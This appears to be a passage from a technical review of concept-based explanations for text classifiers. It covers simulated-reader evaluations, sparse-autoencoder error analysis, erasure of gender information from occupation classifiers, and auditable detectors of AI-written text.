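The type of prompt mattered more than the ranking suggests. Explanations brought a clear gain when class names were hidden but no measurable gain when the real names were shown, so most of the differences between methods come from the hidden-name settings. Local explanations added nothing once the reader had the global ones. On this evidence, someone who only wants to help readers predict a classifier could leave out the concept list for each example.

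### Why raw dimensions did so well

Poché and colleagues included a baseline without any decomposition. It treats each entry of the activation as a concept and describes that concept by the words that activate the entry most. This baseline ranked first on DistilBERT+ and second on T5+, even though its explanations should be confusing if single neurons rarely match single ideas.

Raw dimensions did much worse on the unmodified DistilBERT and T5, where they ranked below giving no explanation. The added ReLU is a likely reason for the difference. It acts on each entry separately, so fine-tuning may tie single entries to single classes. If one entry is positive only for biographies of dentists, its top words will be about dentistry, and a decomposition has little left to separate. But raw dimensions also did fairly well on Llama-3-8B, which had no added ReLU, so the ReLU can't be the whole explanation.

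The result weakens the case for NMF on the classifiers it was designed for. Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on DistilBERT+ and T5+ with two other simulated readers, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. NMF came first with all three readers and raw dimensions second or third, but the difference between the two was not always statistically significant. Anyone who has added a ReLU to a classifier should try reading its most important dimensions before factorising them, since this takes almost no extra work and a decomposition that isn't clearly better may not be worth the effort.

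### A repeat with newer models

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with newer simulated readers and different classifiers. They used semi-NMF, which accepts negative activations, and averaged each score over 100 predictions instead of 20. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the reader, sparse autoencoders scored highest. ICA and semi-NMF also scored higher than no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. In five of six kinds of prompt, word lists scored higher than descriptions that a language model had written from examples.

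The ranking therefore seems fairly robust, but the repeat also showed that a method can rank highly even when readers learn little about the classifier from it.

When the class names are visible, the reader mostly solves the task itself. Given the task and the class names but no examples or explanations, it scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. This is possible because some texts would mislead any model, and some labels may be wrong. On IMDB, the reader gave the correct label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained.

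In one comparison, an obviously better explanation did not raise the average score, which was 71.2% with either one. The classifier separates dentists, physicians and surgeons. For "dentist", the weaker explanation, from SVD, gave a concept with words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as counting against the class. The better one, from the sparse autoencoder, gave a concept with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", marked as counting for it.

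Telling the reader to imitate a classifier, even where its own answer would differ, did not help either and generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled with emotions, where the reader had to separate classes as close as anger and annoyance. The reader can't easily solve that task alone, so the explanation can help it more.

Hiding the class names causes a different problem, which the 2026 study demonstrated with a deliberately useless explanation whose "concepts" are just the class names. It pairs Class_0 with the concept "surgeon", so the reader learns what Class_0 means but nothing about how the classifier works. This explanation scored higher than all the real concept methods in every kind of prompt with hidden names.

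The same leak probably contributed to the original results. If the prompt marks T5+'s concept of words for lawyers as important for Class_6, the reader can tell that Class_6 means "attorney" and can classify the biographies without learning anything else. The effect should be largest without examples, because a reader who has neither examples nor concepts can only guess among meaningless labels, so any hint about their meaning makes the explanation look very successful.

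Together, the two conditions suggest that a simulated reader learns from the concepts what the classes are, but little about how the classifier differs from any other competent classifier. Some gain remained with visible names in 2026. With Qwen-3.5-9B, it was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between settings. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 gave similar results, and concepts helped them more clearly than token attributions or written justifications did. The pattern was reversed with Llama-3.1-8B. None of these readers had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, so a stronger model might make better use of the explanations, though it would also be better at solving the task without them.

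### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Poché and colleagues concede that there is no proof people would rank the methods in the same order. Their main support for simulated readers is *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one human study with seven language models.

In that study, people learned how an app decided whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some were told what caused a decision, and others were told what change to the case would have led to a different one. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's decisions on new cases and stated how confident they were. The two best language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine statistical results. Qwen 2 72B matched all the results on prediction, but did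 poorly on confidence.

The agreement on prediction is encouraging, because ConSim also relies on predictions. But it comes from one study, which used short tables of facts and no concept-based explanations. The study was public, so the models may have been trained on it. Larger models were not reliably better at imitating people, since Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters agreed with people more often than the version with 70 billion.

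Evidence from other fields on whether language models can stand in for people is mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists many comparisons between the two. In one, leaders' results with teams of AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their results with human teams. Another, with 3,200 participants, found that models understate the differences within social groups. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with participants simulated by GPT-4o and found the simulation inaccurate. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models fail as substitutes in situations too far from their training data. Reading a table of numbered concepts from an unfamiliar classifier may well be such a situation.

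A language model will probably also differ from a person because it can look back at all 20 examples and every concept while it answers, whereas a person forgets most of them. It was probably also trained on IMDB reviews with their ratings. A person, however, may remember T5+'s concept of Indian names and places because it looks like a bias.

People, like language models, can tell a good review from a bad one without an explanation, so a human study with the same texts could fail in the same way. CRAFT's experiments fit this pattern, since its concepts helped people mainly on the husky classifier, which had a known bias.

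For text, the closest human evidence comes from a study by Garg and colleagues in which annotators guessed predictions from word clouds. But the annotators saw the concepts for the reviews they were judging. Those concepts can reveal the answer, so ConSim doesn't allow them to be shown. The study therefore doesn't show that people could predict the classifier's output on new reviews.

### A small test with real readers

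Simulated readers are still useful for discarding bad methods before paying for a human study. In their 2026 paper, Poché and colleagues recommend that such tests use several language models, many samples, more of the classifier's mistakes, and tasks that the reader can't easily solve alone. They also recommend including the class-name explanation as a baseline whenever the names are hidden. If a concept method can't beat that baseline, the test gives no evidence that the method conveys anything about the classifier.

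A test with people can follow the same three phases, with visible class names and plenty of texts that the classifier gets wrong. It needs at least three groups. One sees only examples with predictions, another also sees the classifier's concepts, and a third sees concepts from a different classifier trained for the same task. Any sensible list of concepts may help people understand the task, so the second group must outperform the third to show that its members learned something about this particular classifier.

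The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If each person makes predictions for 20 texts and about half of the guesses are right, detecting a gain of 10 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 20 people per group. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 220. Both figures ignore differences in ability between people, so the real numbers would be higher. If the explanations helped people as little as they helped the simulated readers, a study with a few dozen participants would probably not detect the gain.

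## Using the concepts to find errors and remove unwanted information

Developers can use concepts to repair a classifier as well as to understand it. Concepts that are unusually common in misclassified texts may indicate the source of the errors. Developers can also delete concepts that carry information the classifier shouldn't use, such as a person's gender.

### Ranking concepts by the errors around them

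In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) describe SAEfarer, a tool that sorts the units of a sparse autoencoder by the classifier's mistakes. Their example is a BERT model that classifies AG News stories as world, sports, business, or science and technology. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of single tokens at a chosen layer. It has 6,144 units, of which only 8 can be active for any one token. They then record which units each story activates, counting a unit if at least one token in the story activates it.

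Each unit gets its own confusion matrix, which counts the stories that activate it by predicted and true class. To investigate science stories that BERT labels "business", the user selects "Business" as the predicted class and "Sci/Tech" as the true one. SAEfarer then ranks the units by the share of their stories that have this error. Two wildcards allow broader searches:

| Predicted class | True class | Share of the unit's stories that |
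|---|---|---|
| Business | Sci/Tech | are science stories labelled "business" |
| Business | Different | BERT wrongly labels "business" |
| Any | Different | BERT gets wrong |
| Sports | Any | BERT labels "sports", rightly or wrongly |

Ranking units by the share of the stories they are active in that have the error tends to put rare units first. Suppose one unit is active in 400 stories, 60 of which have the error, and another is active in four, two of which have it. The second unit ranks higher, at 50% against 15%, though it can account for only two errors. SAEfarer also shows how common each unit is, so the user can skip the rarest.

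The ranking also ignores how strongly a unit is active. One unit activated most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on "shuttled" and the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. If BERT misclassified a story about the carrier, the mistake would count against a unit that most users would name "Space Shuttle". Counting only stories where the unit's activation exceeds a minimum would reduce this problem.

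Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five doctoral students who work on interpretability. After a tutorial, each student explored the AG News model for 30 minutes. They generally found the rankings helpful and clear, though it wasn't obvious how to sort units by overall error rate. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100.

Their main complaint was that SAEfarer shows only a few words around each active token. Some units had high error rates on stories that seemed easy to confuse, and without the full text the students couldn't tell whether BERT or the label was wrong. The snippets were also hard to reproduce because a token's activation depends on the whole story, so a snippet pasted into the tool's test box may not activate the unit the same way. Some students doubted the autoencoder because they couldn't interpret some units or activate them with their own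 examples. One said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

The pilot gives useful feedback on the design, but it doesn't show that SAEfarer helps people find errors. That would require a comparison with people who read the misclassified stories without the tool.

### Why a concept near an error may not cause it

Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A story about Apple's quarterly results, for example, could reasonably count as business or technology. A "technology companies" unit would be active in many such stories, and BERT would make many mistakes on them even if the unit had no influence on its decisions. Wrong labels can produce the same pattern. At BERT's last layer, a unit that is active only on tokens other than [CLS] cannot affect the prediction.

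The removal test used for flip rates can help show whether the unit contributes to the error and whether it is safe to delete. Suppose the user sets the unit's coefficient to zero in the 400 stories where it is active, 60 of which BERT wrongly labels "business". If the removal corrects 45 mistakes and causes 5 new ones, the unit contributes to the error. If the removal corrects only 3, the unit mostly marks difficult stories. If the removal corrects 45 but causes 100 new mistakes, the unit contributes to the error but is too useful to delete.

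Classifiers often do not use patterns that correlate with a class. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found this in *UNMASK*, where they studied patterns in the text rather than in the activations. A language model proposed the patterns, and statistical tests kept those associated with a class. Another language model then edited texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated class fell, the classifier had used the pattern.

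On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when this pattern was present.

On two sets of film reviews, BERT appeared to use none of the 13 patterns tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment. An editor who removed "awful" would probably have to replace it with another negative word, so the prediction could stay the same even if BERT relied heavily on such words.

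### Deleting gender from an occupation classifier

If a classifier sorts biographies by occupation, its developer may want it to ignore gender. Deleting "he", "she" and first names from the text still leaves other clues to gender. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to predict gender from biographies. It was right 99% of the time with the original text and 90% of the time without explicit gender words.

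Their method, Targeted Concept Erasure (TaCo), deletes concepts from the activations instead. They tested it on Bios, a dataset of about 440,000 biographies with 28 occupations and a label of male or female. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a transformer to predict occupation and collect its last-layer activations for all the occupations together.
2. Decompose them into 20 concepts with SVD, PCA or ICA.
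3. Train a second classifier, a small neural network, to predict gender from the same activations.
4. Calculate each concept's Sobol index twice, once for gender and once for occupation.
5. Sort the concepts by the ratio of the two and delete those with the highest ratios.
6. Rebuild the activations from the remaining concepts and train a new head to predict occupation.

The encoder stays the same, so the method needs little compute. In her thesis, Jourdan describes three of RoBERTa's SVD concepts, numbered in order of deletion:

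| Concept | Content | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | words such as "he" and "she" | 32% | 5% | 6.4 |
| 8 | occupations with a gender imbalance, such as dietitian (93% women) and software engineer (16%) | 16% | 12% | 1.3 |
| 19 | professors (45% women) | 12% | 33% | 0.4 |

Concept 1 is an easy choice. Concept 8 is harder, because what it reveals about gender comes largely from what it reveals about occupation. After each deletion, Jourdan trained new classifiers to predict gender and occupation from what was left:

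| RoBERTa | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 96% | 86.4% |
| One concept deleted | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| Four concepts deleted | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Trained on text without gender words | 79.8% | 86.0% |

Someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess their gender correctly 62% of the time, so gender can be predicted at least that accurately from any activations that fully preserve occupation. Deleting four concepts lowers the accuracy of predicting gender about halfway from 96% to 62%, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting occupation. Jourdan found that deleting 13 concepts was the best compromise. Accuracy on occupation began to fall with the 14th.

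DistilBERT gave similar results. DeBERTa's activations already contained little information about gender, so TaCo had less to remove. The paper also covers T5 and compares TaCo with methods designed to hide gender from linear classifiers. A two-layer network could still recover gender after two of these methods, LEACE and RLACE. TaCo with SVD or PCA left less gender information for the network to recover, while ICA did worse.

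The choice between SVD and PCA is less clear. In the thesis, SVD did slightly better as long as accuracy on occupation held up, but in the later version of the paper, PCA did slightly better under the same condition. COCKATIEL's word highlights made sense for the SVD concepts but not for the PCA ones, which is surprising because the two methods are nearly the same. If such a small difference can make the concepts unreadable, a developer who wants to know what they are deleting should check the highlights for each new model.

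### What deletion leaves behind

TaCo's deletion destroys the coefficients of the deleted concepts, but the remaining concepts may contain the same information. The 79.4% accuracy on gender after four deletions shows that much of the gender information was still there. Jourdan and colleagues' claim that TaCo destroys information instead of hiding it, so that no model can recover it, is therefore too strong.

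In the thesis, Jourdan argues that the concepts' orthogonality prevents this, but orthogonality rules out only correlation. Suppose the coefficient of concept 1 is 0 in biographies of women and equally often −1 or 1 in those of men. Let concept 2 have a coefficient of −2/3 for women and 1/3 for men. If a third of the biographies are of women, the two coefficients are uncorrelated, as SVD requires. Yet deleting concept 1 does not hide gender, because concept 2 still separates the two groups perfectly. If the gender classifier in step 3 used only concept 1, concept 2 would get an importance of zero. Training a new gender classifier after each deletion and recalculating the indices would reveal the problem, though it takes more compute.

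Failure to recover gender is also weak evidence of its removal if the classifier used is weak. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example with two groups of two points each, where no straight line separates the groups after LEACE but a curved one does. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier on Bios activations and reported results for the most successful. After the best earlier erasure method they tested, gender could still be predicted with accuracy 14 percentage points above chance for a fine-tuned BERT and 8 points above chance for BERT with its original weights.

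They didn't test TaCo, so these figures show only that similar methods can leave in a lot of unwanted information. Their method, Obliviator, reduced accuracy on gender to about chance but lost some accuracy on occupation. Some loss is unavoidable when the two are correlated, because information that perfectly identifies someone's occupation also helps predict their gender.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removing an attribute so that nonlinear classifiers can't recover it as largely an open problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, list TaCo among the methods with limited guarantees. They prove that their own method removes an attribute completely under ideal conditions, including that the attribute is independent of all the information to be kept. Gender and occupation in Bios don't meet this condition. Simai and colleagues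 acknowledge that it is idealised, though small violations did only a little damage in their simulations.

TaCo also does not change the encoder, so RoBERTa still computes gender in its earlier layers, where anyone with access to the model can read it. Gender may have influenced the remaining concepts too. If the encoder treats "assisted in surgery" as a sign of a nurse in a woman's biography and of a surgeon in a man's, the last layer represents this as a difference in occupation, and deleting the "he" and "she" concept there does not remove it.

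Jourdan and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict gender, but not whether the new occupation classifier made as many mistakes about women as about men. A developer should measure both, because low accuracy in predicting gender doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

### Toxic comments and AI-written reviews

Deleting unwanted information isn't always the best way to fix a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava also studied classifiers that detect toxic comments, which can wrongly flag a comment because it mentions a group such as Muslims or gay people. Their method found ten text patterns, six of which contained words for such groups. Edits to the text confirmed that BERT and RoBERTa used these patterns.

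They then retrained only the head, on examples balanced so that each pattern occurred equally often in toxic and harmless comments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Using LEACE to delete the patterns from the activations raised the lowest accuracy to only about 65% for both models. On MNLI, however, retraining the head didn't help, and LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points. A developer could balance the training examples by last-layer concepts in the same way.

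Detectors of AI-written text can also harm people, for example when a university accuses a student of cheating. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-2B as a detector and trained sparse autoencoders on four of its layers. A language model described each autoencoder unit, and they kept only the units whose descriptions predicted their activity in other texts well. A linear classifier then used these units to decide whether a text was AI-written.

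This produces a new detector with nearly the same performance as the original. Its F1 score was 96.8% on texts like those used for training, compared with 98.0% for the original, and both scored about 75% on texts from new sources. A version built from Gemma's activations before fine-tuning reached 92% on the new sources, so the weakness seems to come from fine-tuning rather than from the use of concepts.

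The concepts were most revealing on peer reviews of scientific papers, where every trained detector was almost perfect. Dugan and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too easy. One of the most influential units responded to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o. Another responded to an opening square bracket in lists, which occurred in 7 human reviews and 22,541 by Llama. The detector had partly learned the formatting of this collection, so a person who used the same formatting could be falsely accused of using AI.

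To check whether the units mattered, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. On peer reviews, the detector's score moved in the expected direction for 99% of the units, and the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the unit's importance. On the more varied texts, the figures were 73% and 0.62. The rewrites also changed other units, so they don't completely isolate each unit's effect.

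Dugan and colleagues argue that a quirk found consistently in AI-written text may be legitimate evidence, so they leave the decision about removing the formatting units to whoever runs the detector. That person has to rely on the units' descriptions, which are often too broad. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions matched their units almost perfectly, but the others also covered cases in which the unit was inactive. Removing a unit described as "double colons after bold headings" may therefore leave the detector still responding to some of these double colons.
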